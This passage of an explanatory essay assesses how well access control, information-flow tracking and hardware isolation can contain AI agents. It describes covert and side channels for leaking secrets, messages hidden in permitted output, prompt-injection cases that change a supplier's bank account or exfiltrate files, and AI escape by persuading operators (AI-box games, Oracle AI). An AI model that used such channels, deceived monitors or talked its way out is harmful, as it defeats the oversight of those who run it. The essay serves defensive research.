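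Haider repeats Yampolskiy's argument about the command "Disobey this order". Obeying it means disobeying it, and vice versa, so nobody can have complete control through explicit orders. But a gate doesn't depend on the agent obeying anything. Brcic and Yampolskiy write that the proof covers only "degenerate conditions", and that it would apply equally to controlling a human, or even oneself. Their survey lists uncontainability and unverifiability as separate impossibility results, but derives both from Rice's theorem, so neither adds evidence beyond that theorem.

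Haider's other argument uses Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system can't, in general, prove its own soundness. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove that the consequences are good, and it plans to build a more powerful successor. It may be unable to prove that the successor's proofs are trustworthy. That makes it hard to pass a guarantee from one AI to the next, but someone who uses access control to restrict the successor doesn't need to trust its reasoning.

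Löb's theorem does affect the gate's own proof in one respect, because the proof relies on a logic that can't prove its own soundness. This rules out perfect security in the strict sense, but a conditional guarantee only has to list the logic among its assumptions, as seL4's does.

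## Can information leave through a boundary that enforces every permission?

The gates described so far block forbidden actions, such as a payment over the cap. But a program with access to a secret may be able to pass it on without doing anything forbidden. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to prevent this. In Lampson's example, a customer runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data. The customer can point to wrong results and demand compensation, but will usually never find out if the service passes the data to the service's owner. An AI agent working on a company's records is in the same position as the service.

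Lampson sorted the ways out into three kinds:

- **Storage.** The confined program writes something that another program can read, such as a file.
- **Legitimate channels.** The program hides information in output it is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, which can carry a few bits or tens of bits even if its form is restricted.
- **Covert channels.** The information travels by a path that nobody meant for communication, such as the program's effect on how busy the computer is.

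Access control can close the storage channels if designers find them all. It can't close the legitimate channels without stopping the work that uses them. It also can't stop an agent from signaling through how busy it makes the computer, because the access matrix has no entry for that.

Total isolation, in which the confined program never calls any other program, would close all three. Lampson called this impractical, because even waiting for a turn on the processor involves the operating system. He instead proposed "masking", in which the customer determines everything the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For instance, the customer works out the bill from published prices, and the operating system slows the program down or adds pointless disk requests until its load matches what the customer specified. This works against any program, however capable, because what outsiders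 can observe no longer depends on the program. Lampson expected masking to use a lot of computing resources, and suggested limiting the rate of the leak as an alternative that would use fewer.

Covert channels can also carry information into a system. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) describes an accounts program that takes hidden input from an untrusted user and prints cheques it shouldn't. It also points out that covert channels are irrelevant where a program is allowed to release the information openly. For example, an agent that can email anyone can send information out without a covert channel.

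### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a formal definition of "nothing leaks". They describe a computer as a machine whose state changes with each command, and in which the state determines what each user sees. Let w be any sequence of commands from all users, and let G be a group of users. G does not interfere with user u if, for every w,

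$$\text{view}_u(w) = \text{view}_u(w \text{ with all of } G\text{'s commands removed}).$$

Suppose an agent and a clerk share an empty disk of 100 gigabytes. The clerk can't open the agent's files but can see how much space is free. If the agent saves 10 gigabytes, the clerk sees 90 free instead of 100. The agent therefore interferes with the clerk, although neither has exceeded a permission. If the owner gives each of them a fixed 50 gigabytes, the clerk sees the same number whether or not the agent saves anything, but one half of the disk may stand empty while the other is full.

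The definition covers every sequence of commands, so a proof of noninterference holds for every agent. But the proof covers only what the model includes in the view. Goguen and Meseguer wrote that users can presumably get information outside the system too, and said they had not tried to describe this. The most important omission is time. If the clerk's answer takes two milliseconds when the agent is idle and three when it is busy, the model treats the two answers as identical.

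Most noninterference proofs, including seL4's, leave out time because including it would require an exact account of how long every operation takes in every state of the processor, which manufacturers don't generally publish. According to Purdue University lecture slides, Steven Lipner considered another solution in 1975, in which each program would see only a virtual clock that depends on its own activity. It was unclear whether this could work, because users can also sense time from outside the computer. Lipner concluded that closing the covert channels would carry "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

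### How much gets out through a slow leak

The capacity of a channel is the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably with the best possible encoding. A more capable agent may get closer to that rate, but no agent can exceed it. Correctly limiting the capacity therefore limits how fast any agent can leak information through the channel.

One bit a second is 86,400 bits a day, or 10.8 kilobytes, which is about five pages of plain text. Noise reduces the rate. If a channel carries r bits a second and each arrives wrong with probability p, its capacity is

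$$C = r\,\bigl(1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr).$$

*Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* (Proctor and Neumann, 1992) gives an example of a channel that sends one bit every thousand seconds, with a quarter of the bits wrong. By the formula, that channel can carry about 16 bits a day. The noise delays the leak but doesn't prevent it. A spy who wants the answer to one yes-or-no question would get a single unreliable answer in 17 minutes, and could be 99% sure after about five hours of repeated answers.

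Whether a given rate is tolerable depends mostly on the size of the secret:

| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 1 bit a second | Time at 1 bit per 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to a yes-or-no question | 1 | 1 second | 17 minutes |
| Encryption key | 256 | 4 minutes | 3 days |
| Page of text | 16,000 | 4.4 hours | 6 months |
| AI model with 405 billion parameters of 16 bits | 6.5 trillion | 205,000 years | 205 million years |

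Limiting the channel to one bit a second would stop an agent from copying out a model of that size, but would do little to stop it from sending out the key that encrypts the model.

The US Department of Defense (1985) built its security standard, known as the Orange Book, around limits on the speed of covert channels. Systems in one of the higher classes had to avoid storage channels faster than one bit a second and be able to record the use of any faster than one bit every ten seconds. The standard described channels below one bit a second as "acceptable in most application environments". Designers accepted these slow channels because covert channels mostly come from sharing. A computer runs efficiently when it gives memory and processor time to whichever program needs them, but then what each program gets depends on what the others are doing.

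Proctor and Neumann thought this tolerance was a mistake. A slow leak is harmless if the secret loses its value before it gets out, as some battlefield information does, but security officers usually care whether a secret leaks at all. Developers also seemed to assume that a channel too hard for them to remove would be too hard for an attacker to use. Proctor and Neumann called that "clearly fallacious", and the assumption becomes less plausible as attackers become more able. They would tolerate most covert channels on a system that runs only rigorously reviewed programs, but such a system can't have a compiler or a command interpreter, and coding agents normally have both.

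### What programs share inside the processor

A program that holds a secret can send it deliberately through a covert channel or reveal it by accident through a side channel, such as the time an operation takes. An agent might use a covert channel to send information out, or a side channel to learn about the software that confines it.

Processors have many such channels because they keep recently used data in small, fast memories called caches. Two programs that can't read each other's data may still share a cache, so one can affect how quickly the other runs. The processor flaw Spectre made these channels much more serious. When a processor runs instructions based on a wrong prediction, it discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, and these can depend on data the program wasn't permitted to read. Such leaks can also happen inside a correct, non-malicious program, so proving the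 program correct doesn't prevent them.

Rowhammer, the memory fault mentioned earlier, affects integrity instead, and the hardware's check on addresses doesn't prevent it.

Spectre and Rowhammer can both succeed while every permission check works as designed. The proofs about software assumed that discarded instructions have no visible effect and that memory keeps its contents until something writes to it, but real chips had neither property. Limiting a channel's capacity helps somewhat against leaks like Spectre but not against Rowhammer, where a single changed bit in the wrong place can be enough to grant a permission.

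### Closing the channels

The most thorough defence is to share nothing between levels of secrecy. Proctor and Neumann describe a system with a separate, unconnected computer for each level. The computers themselves then have no covert channels between levels, but people have to retype data or carry it across. If the work needs much coordination, the procedures become complicated and people make mistakes that leak data. Proctor and Neumann therefore preferred to keep the processors separate and share only specially designed disks and network equipment.

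Programs can also take turns on one processor if the operating system hides the effects of each turn. Ge, Yarom and colleagues built this into seL4 and tested it on Arm and x86 processors (*Time Protection*, 2018). The kernel divides the larger caches between programs. At each switch, it clears the smaller ones and then waits, so that every switch takes the same time. This applies Lampson's masking to the processor, and the waiting is part of the overhead.

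The method depends on hardware that lets the kernel clear or divide everything the programs share. Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney group behind seL4, concludes on its *Time Protection* project page that complete protection isn't possible on present hardware. The group's partners at ETH Zurich have designed a processor instruction that clears the shared state with little overhead, but it is still only a candidate for the RISC-V standard.

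The proof isn't finished either. *Where are we with Time Protection* (Sison, 2026) reported in September that the original plan would have broken seL4's existing proofs in more than 685 places. Letting two programs exchange data raises further problems. Copying the data instead of sharing memory closed the channels but added about 19–34% overhead per page of memory. Another method, trying to clear the shared cache indirectly, still leaked when the shared area was large.

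Another option is a one-way link, or data diode. It has to block even confirmations, since they carry information back to the sender. For this reason, the NICTA researchers who proved seL4's confidentiality ruled out messages between partitions in which the sender waits for the receiver, so the sender can't tell whether a message arrived. With only a link into its computer, an agent can read the news but not report anything. With only a link out, it can report but not receive new questions. Most jobs need both directions, and adding a second link in the opposite direction restores two-way communication.

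Disconnecting the computer from all networks can suit a single long calculation, but not an agent that has to look things up or use online services.

### A hypervisor for hostile AI

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) combines several of these defences in a design for running an AI that may be trying to escape. Normally, a hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as the programs it controls. In Guillotine, the model and the hypervisor have separate cores and separate memory, and no wire connects the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory. This separation removes many side channels. The hypervisor can pause the model's cores, inspect and change their contents, or switch them off.

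To use a network, a disk or a graphics processor, the model must write a request to a small shared area of memory. The hypervisor examines the request and operates the device itself. Each connection requires a capability token from the hypervisor. Guillotine hypervisors also identify themselves to other computers and refuse connections from each other, so contained models can't cooperate.

The design has six levels of isolation: normal operation, extra restrictions, loss of all connections, a complete power-down with the cables disconnected, cutting the cables, and destroying the hardware. Seven administrators control the level. It takes three of them to tighten it and five to loosen it. An AI trying to talk its way out would therefore have to persuade five people, and it would also need five on its side to prevent the others from tightening the restrictions.

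Schneier (2025), in *Regulating AI Behavior with a Hypervisor*, notes that many proposed AI safety policies lack robust technical enforcement. Guillotine is an unusually concrete attempt to supply it, but Mickens and colleagues report no working version and no measurements. Graphics processors do most of a large model's calculations, so it could be very slow for the hypervisor to inspect every request to them.

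Guillotine also relies on a detector to recognise when the model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues include the detector in the trusted base but leave its design open. At the normal level, the model can send any output that the hypervisor and the detector let through, and separate cores don't stop a message hidden in a permitted output. So the physical separation doesn't depend on the AI's ability, but the decision to use the stricter levels does, because a more able AI would be better at looking harmless.

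### Limiting an agent by counting bits

Some researchers hope that restricting how much information an agent can send or receive will remove the need to judge its behaviour. An agent that can send only n bits has at most 2ⁿ possible outputs. If n is 1, the owner can consider in advance what would happen after each of the two outputs. If both outcomes are acceptable, no agent can cause harm through its output, however intelligent it is.

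Even an agent that can only answer yes or no can do harm with that one bit. If the question is whether a new drug is safe, a false "yes" could kill people, so both answers have to be acceptable even when they are false. The timing of the answer also carries information. An agent that can reply at any second of the day can send another log₂ 86,400 ≈ 16.4 bits, so the boundary has to release the answer at a fixed time, and release a default answer if the agent hasn't finished. Repeated questions let more information out, up to a thousand bits for a thousand yes-or-no answers.

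Some tasks leave the agent little choice of output. Kumar's factoring box, described earlier, printed whatever two numbers the AI supplied. If it printed them only after checking that they were primes with the right product, and always put the smaller one first, the AI could choose only whether to give the one possible answer. But a theorem has many valid proofs, and the choice between them can carry a message. The box could report only that a proof checker had accepted the proof, but then mathematicians wouldn't learn why the theorem was true.

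Ordinary work allows far too many possible outputs to check. An email of 100 words has about 600 characters. English carries roughly one bit of information per character, so the number of different emails of that length is about 2⁶⁰⁰, which has 181 digits.

The argument for restricting input is that intelligence can't replace missing information. Suppose someone chooses a 128-bit key at random and the agent has received at most k bits of information about it. The chance that its first guess is right is then at most

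$$2^{k-128}.$$

With k = 20, that is about one in 3 × 10³², and it is the same for a superintelligence as for a pocket calculator. RSA encryption does not give this assurance, because the public key determines the private one.

The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a more general limit. Each bit of information that a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the uncertainty about the system's state by at most one bit more than it could without observing the system. Supporters of limiting an agent's inputs conclude that the agent can't escape if it has less information about the outside world than an escape requires.

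That follows, but nobody knows how much information an escape requires. A random key is a special case because its owner deliberately made it unpredictable. Most of what surrounds an agent is standard hardware, widely used software and people who behave in familiar ways. A language model's training covers all of these before anyone puts it in a box, so limiting what it receives afterwards is too late to keep that information from it. A little information can also give access to much more, as when a short password unlocks a long document. Supporters reply that the box would keep the document from the agent too, but it does so only until the agent escapes.

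A developer could instead train a model only on abstract mathematics and run it without a clock, a network or any source of randomness. Such a model would know much less about people and computers, although the choice of problems might still reveal something about whoever set them. It could be useful for proving theorems, but an AI meant to find a cure for cancer needs to know chemistry and human biology, and one that answers a company's customers must know about people and be able to write to them.

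## How much protection is left once the agent has the access its task needs?

An agent that answers a company's customers has to read messages from strangers and reply to them, and an agent that pays bills has to be able to send money. Even if the kernel is flawless and nothing leaks through covert channels, both can do harm with permissions their owner gave them on purpose. Access control prevents only harm that requires permissions the agent doesn't have, so its value depends on how much harm the agent can do with the permissions it does have.

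### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells the "nearly true" story of a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one day a user named the billing file as the place to send the output. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

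Every permission check worked, but the compiler had authority from both the company and the user and couldn't indicate which it was using for a particular write. Making the compiler check file names would have meant changing it whenever someone added a sensitive file. Tymshare gave programs a way to choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy concluded that capability tokens were the answer. The company gives the compiler a token for the statistics file, and the user gives it a token for the output file. A user without a token for the billing records can't pass one on, and the compiler doesn't have to determine whose authority applies.

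David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. Databases once had a similar problem, because attackers could type commands into a form and the database would run them. Programmers solved it by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whether that came from its user or a stranger's email. Training and filters make prompt injection less likely to work, but David C thinks nothing may ever rule it out.

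Capability tokens help less here than they did at Tymshare. The compiler's programmers decided in advance which token went with which job, whereas an agent's model chooses each time, after reading the stranger's text. If it holds a token for the user's bank account, planted text can lead it to use that token for the stranger's benefit. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading mail from the public could then do only what any member of the public may do. That would be safe, but it would rule out much of what people want from an assistant with access to their mailbox.

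Planted text isn't the only danger. An agent that makes a mistake, or pursues a goal of its own, can misuse the same permissions.

### What narrow permissions stopped

Alhindi measured how much narrow permissions help when planted text fools an agent. The agent ran on seL4 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini for banking and messaging tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Muruaga also used. It ran 37 tasks without an attack and 249 task-attack pairs, three times each. Alhindi compared a setup where the agent could call every function with one where it held capability tokens only for the functions its task needed. The model saw the same list of functions in both setups, so it could still try to call forbidden ones.

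| | Every function | Only the functions the task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, model fooled by text | 48% | 7% |
| Attacks that succeed, attacker's code in control | 99.6% | 27% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 68% | 58% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 46% | 43% |

Moving the agent to seL4 did little by itself to change the success rate of attacks, which was 52% in the ordinary version of the benchmark. With narrow permissions, the kernel refused all 2,095 calls that the fooled model attempted to functions it wasn't permitted to use. Of the 358 attacks that had worked with every function available, the kernel stopped 233 by refusing a call. Another 90 failed without a refusal, for instance because the model ignored the planted text that time, and 35 succeeded again. A further 17 attacks succeeded that had failed before. Every attack that succeeded under narrow permissions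 used only functions that the user's own task needed. In about half of them, the agent had permission to send money because it had a bill to pay, and it sent money to the attacker.

The second row of the table is more relevant to an agent of any ability. For this test, Alhindi replaced the model with a script that made every call the attack required. The kernel stopped 181 of the 248 attacks that the script could otherwise carry out (73%), and the other 67 (27%) got through. The 7% in the first row is so low partly because GPT-4o-mini did not reliably carry out the planted instructions. A more capable model that obeyed them would probably come closer to the script's 27%.

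Even the 27% figure could be higher with a different set of attacks. AgentDojo pairs each task with the same set of attacker goals, many of which need functions that the task doesn't. A real attacker who knew that an agent could send money would choose a goal that used that function.

The share of tasks completed fell from 68% to 58%. The drop was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the test could easily miss a real drop of that size. Some tasks failed because the model tried to call a function it didn't need and the kernel blocked the call.

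Alhindi took the permissions in this experiment from AgentDojo's reference solution to each task and calls this a best case, since an owner who sets permissions before knowing the task would probably grant more. The model is old, and the kernel's proofs don't cover the seL4 build used, which was a debugging version on an emulated processor. But the attacks that succeeded used only permitted functions, so they would get past a fully verified kernel too.

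### A team that was unsafe as a whole

Some permissions are dangerous mainly in combination. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule of thumb for spotting such combinations. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

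If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does. An email assistant normally has all three. Its owner could remove one of them by letting it read only mail from trusted senders, keeping it away from real data, or letting it write only to trusted recipients. An agent's access can also change during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens any internal system.

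In Alhindi's accounts team, each of the five agents followed this rule. The email agent could read suppliers' messages but had no private data and couldn't change anything. It passed invoices to an invoice agent, which passed its results to a coordinator that could edit the list of suppliers' bank accounts. The invoice agent also wrote notes in a shared ledger that the approval and payment agents read. A supplier's words could therefore reach agents that saw private data and could act on it.

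A program found this before the team ever ran, by following every path along which the agents could pass text. Let R(U) be the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, and R(P) the set that private data can reach. The team breaks the rule if

$$\text{some agent } a \in R(U) \cap R(P) \text{ can change state or send something out.}$$

Four of the five agents met this condition. Because the kernel allows no other paths and the permissions can't change after the system starts, the search couldn't miss a route between agents within the system, as long as its description of the tools was right.

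Alhindi then tested the team by planting an instruction in a supplier's email. In 23 of 40 runs the instruction reached the coordinator, and in 7 the coordinator changed the supplier's bank account on file. No money went to the wrong account, because the team had approved the invoices with the old account details, but the next payment would have gone to the new account.

The remedy was to replace the email agent with a small program that contains no model and passes on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each message. In 40 runs of the redesigned team, no part of the instruction reached any agent and no account changed. One email and one model are weak evidence of how often the original team would fail. The result for the redesigned team is more convincing, because the text has no path to an agent as long as the program checks the four fields properly. But this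 remedy works only because the team needs nothing else from the message, so it would not suit an agent that handles complaints, which has to read them.

The Rule of Two is meant to prevent harm that starts with an outsider's text. The rule lets an agent that reads only trusted material hold private data and act without supervision, so it doesn't defend against an agent with harmful goals of its own. Meta itself says that following the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges.

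### An approved address

Owners often limit an agent's network access to a list of approved addresses. The leak from Anthropic's office agent, mentioned earlier, went through an address on such a list. Instructions hidden in one file made the agent upload the user's other files. Anthropic writes that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated". The software that filtered the connection checked only where the files were going.

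The company now treats each entry on its list as a grant of every function the agent can reach at that address, where before it had thought of the list as a filter on destinations. In this case, those functions included uploading files to any account. The company added a check inside the agent's virtual machine that lets requests through to Anthropic's servers only if they carry the session token issued to that machine. The check had to go there because requests from this product look the same at the servers as requests from any other customer. The fix is similar to Hardy's, because the boundary now checks whose authority a request is made under as well as where it is going.

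Anthropic could fix this hole because it understood both ends of the connection. But most services an agent uses belong to someone else, and their owners can add functions after the address is on the allowlist. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that credentials may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is authorised to do there. Anyone who wants to grant an agent one function instead of a whole service needs a gate that can interpret individual requests.

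### Limits on arguments

Permission to send money doesn't limit who can receive it. One way to add that limit is to check the details of each call, as the 100-euro gate checks the amount. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks calls to any tool this way and has a language model write the rules.

In their example, a user asks an agent to do whatever a certain email from Alice says. From the request alone, the model writes a first policy that permits only a search for that email. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The agent now needs more permissions, so the model proposes a new policy. An automatic solver for logical formulas compares the two. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P permits, the new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

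$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Any change that widens the policy needs approval, so this one has to wait. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to messages sent to that name, a change that needs no approval. One of the recent messages contains planted text asking for the whole mailbox to be sent to a stranger. Even if this text fools the model that writes the policy, the solver detects that the proposed policy is wider, and the approver can refuse it.

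On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark from 70.3% to 3.9%, while the agents completed about as many tasks as before. To simulate a careless user, Shi and colleagues had the system approve every wider policy automatically, so permissions could grow whenever the model proposed it. The tests therefore show how well a model writes policies against a known set of attacks, not how much protection the access controls guarantee. When a person reviewed the first policy and every later expansion, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the updates needed such a review, which matters because people who get too many requests stop reading them.

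Progent assumes that the user's request is honest and that whoever approves the expansions judges them correctly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees also depend heavily on correct and complete policies, which are easy to get wrong. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions the task needs, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid ones.

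A rule can restrict payments to the supplier's account, but if the account number appears only on the invoice, the rule depends on a document that may be forged.

### Tracking where data came from

Whether an account number is safe to use depends on where it came from, such as the owner's list of payees or a stranger's email, and the agent can't tell this from the number alone. Two designs, CaMeL and FIDES, therefore track the source of each piece of data and check it when the agent acts. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), such systems usually label data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret. Both designs also split the work between two models so that the one planning actions doesn't have to read untrusted text.

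*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works. The planning model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text. Other software runs the program, tracks which data each value depends on, and checks a policy at every tool call. Planted text can distort a summary or affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step to the program.

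CaMeL's protection can greatly reduce how many tasks an agent completes. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested several defences with a recent model, which resisted all the selected older attacks even without a defence. On newly written cases, 17.5% of attacks succeeded without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, another defence tested, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. Given those results, many owners would choose PromptArmor. CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task with CaMeL took 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output as with no defence.

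CaMeL's guarantee doesn't extend to a team of agents that each use it. A sub-agent treats its parent agent's request as if it came from a trusted user. If the parent includes a summary of a stranger's text in that request, the sub-agent's planning model treats the stranger's words as instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents that were each secure alone. Their solution sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their team benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channels. Attacks rarely succeeded through this gap in the benchmark, but an attacker who knew about it could target it.

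*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which enforces two main policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read everything the data came from. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, the agent may send a summary of both only to Ben and Carla.

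FIDES keeps the planning model's decisions trusted by putting untrusted results into storage and showing the model only a label for them. The model can then forward three emails to a colleague without reading them. If the task depends on their content, the planning model can have an isolated model answer a narrow question, such as whether any of the emails contains a meeting request. The answer is a single bit, so the policy may allow it to affect what the agent does next.

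With the policies switched on, no attack in AgentDojo succeeded in violating them, whereas 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent with no policies. The following table gives the share of tasks that agents using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
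| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same policies. But for an owner who currently has no policies, adopting FIDES with these policies would lower the average completion rate across the four task groups from 84% to 50%. A better model recovers part of this loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

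Other losses are intentional. In 44% of the banking tasks, the right action depends on the data the agent reads. Many banking tasks ask it to read a file and follow the instructions there, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks the payment once the agent has read the file, because a successful prompt injection would also make the agent obey instructions in a file. Under these policies, even a better model can't complete such a task unless someone first declares the file trustworthy.

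FIDES depends on correct labels, and the labels in the experiment were nearly ideal because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly the kinds of data that AgentDojo's attacks use. In a real company, somebody would have to work out which data a stranger could have influenced. FIDES also doesn't stop an agent from revealing a secret through its choice or timing of actions. Preventing that would require enforcing noninterference, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive for useful agents.

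FIDES trusts its models and its user, which is its most important assumption when the agent might be untrustworthy. CaMeL also trusts the program its planning model writes. A planning model with harmful aims could write a harmful plan, and the rule against untrusted influence would not block it. The restriction on who may receive data would still help, because it doesn't depend on why the agent sends something.

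An agent can also cause harm by trusting its user. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, an employee was tricked into giving a coding agent a prompt with instructions to send out credentials. The agent sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, the model had nothing suspicious to detect, and only limits on file and network access could have stopped the agent.

### Who writes the policy when the task is open-ended?

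A request to pay invoice 745 nearly determines what access a policy should allow the agent, but a request to find out why sales fell last month does not, because nobody knows yet which records the agent will need. Zhou and Zhang survey several ways to get a policy in such cases. People can write rules in advance, or software can extract them from a company's written guidelines. A model can also derive them from the task, as in Progent, or predict them from what the user has allowed before.

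Each way of setting an agent's limits can go wrong. Someone who writes rules for a whole job has to permit enough for every task the job might involve, which can be more than the current task needs. A model can fit the rules to one task, but it may misunderstand the task. If the agent may be untrustworthy, it shouldn't write its own limits.

Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege has to begin earlier, when the agent picks a plan. Suppose one plan for the sales question uses monthly totals and another uses every customer's purchase history. A system that grants exactly what the second plan needs has followed the usual rule, yet it has exposed far more data than the question required. They would have the agent look for a plan π such that

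$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad\text{and}\quad A(\pi) \subseteq G,$$

where Π_q(g) is the set of plans that reach the goal g with at least quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs, and G is the set of permissions already granted. The agent should request more only if it finds no such plan. This is sensible, but the owner has to rely on the agent's search. An agent that wanted more access could leave out the modest plan, and the owner might not know that one existed.

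An agent often has to explore before it can choose between plans. Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration and deciding on further permissions afterwards. For the sales question, this could mean letting the agent see which tables exist before it may open any of them.

They also separate information that helps the agent use a permission from information that would extend the permission. If the owner has approved sending a report to Alice, a trusted directory can supply Alice's address. An instruction in a document to copy in Bob can't make Bob an approved recipient, however relevant the document is to the task. The distinction applies even to the one-bit answers in FIDES. If the agent asks whether a draft is approved for release, a "yes" should count only if it comes from someone with the right to approve it.

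Most of this is still a research programme. Current benchmarks mainly record what agents did, and Zhou and Zhang want them to also record what the agents could have done. An agent with far too much access looks harmless in any test where it happens not to use the excess access.

### Usefulness against restriction

How much protection remains depends mostly on how much freedom the task requires. The accounts team needed only four fields from each email, so the redesign could cut off the stranger's text without losing anything the team used. In the banking tasks that FIDES blocks, the owner wants the agent to follow instructions it finds in a document. Finer rules can limit the recipient and the amount, but if the document can still decide anything that matters, anyone who can alter the document can decide it too.

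Restrictions hinder more capable models less. o1 got more done within FIDES than GPT-4o did, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their separate channels hindered models less as the models improved, and hindered the strongest only modestly. But greater capability makes each remaining permission more dangerous. An agent allowed to write to customers can do more damage if it is more persuasive, even with the same permissions.

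Better agents also tend to get more access. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access is now routine there, and the company says it makes its developers more productive. It also argues that organizations give up more by not using agents as agents become able to do the work of a person or a team. Owners therefore have the strongest reasons to relax the restrictions that would protect them most.

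David C recommends assuming that an attacker could use the agent's tools directly, and asking what the worst result would be. If the owner can't tolerate the risk that remains, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job. An agent behind the payment gate can cost the owner at most 100 euros a day, however capable it is. The worst result is much harder to estimate for an agent that can shut down a service or write to every customer, and the owner can often limit the damage only by giving the agent less of the job.

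## Can an agent get past the boundary through the people who run it?

The payment gate blocks spending above 100 euros a day because someone set that limit. If the owner changes it to 100,000, the gate enforces the new limit just as strictly. An agent that can't get past the gate could therefore try to persuade the owner to raise the limit, and no theorem about the gate covers that.

People are part of the trusted base wherever they can change how the access control system behaves. They grant permissions, approve actions that the rules leave to their judgment, install updates and turn checks off for repairs. Even someone who only reads an agent's output may act on it, using permissions the agent doesn't have.

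### The AI-box games

In 2002, some people wanted to keep any superintelligence in a sealed computer with a single text channel to its operators. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued that it would persuade the operators to let it out, and offered to play the AI in a private chat with anyone who disagreed.

Under the rules that Yudkowsky published after the first two games, the gatekeeper has to keep talking for an agreed time but may refuse to let the AI out for any reason or none. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets it out, and neither player may reveal what was said. Yudkowsky won both of those games, with $10 and $20 at stake. *Shut up and do the impossible!* reports three more games for higher stakes. Yudkowsky won the first, lost the other two, and then stopped playing.

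These games show little more than that some people who were sure they would refuse didn't. There were only five, the same person played the AI each time, and because of the secrecy no one can find out why three gatekeepers gave in. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The rules also favour the AI in some ways. The person playing the AI decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, and the gatekeeper can't consult anyone. But a real gatekeeper would have to hold out for years against something much cleverer than Yudkowsky. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage also found the rules lacking and wrote a modified set.

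### An AI that only answers questions

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute examined a related proposal, an "Oracle AI" that can only answer questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that confinement is worthwhile even if the AI might persuade people to release it, because confinement closes the physical escape routes. It also argues that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe AI that acts by itself. Groups with opposed politics would want different values in an AI that acts, but they would all want an oracle to stay confined and answer accurately.

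An oracle could still persuade its users, give them designs with hidden flaws, or become so important to the economy that nobody dares switch it off. One of the paper's precautions is to check a random sample of answers after the oracle has given them, so that it can't tell in advance which ones people will check. If a fraction f of the answers is false, the chance that m random checks all pass is

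$$(1-f)^m.$$

For f = 0.3% and m = 1,000, the chance that every check passes is about 5%. If a thousand checks pass, people can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of the answers are false. But 0.3% of a million answers is 3,000, and a hostile oracle might need only one false answer. The method also works only for questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time.

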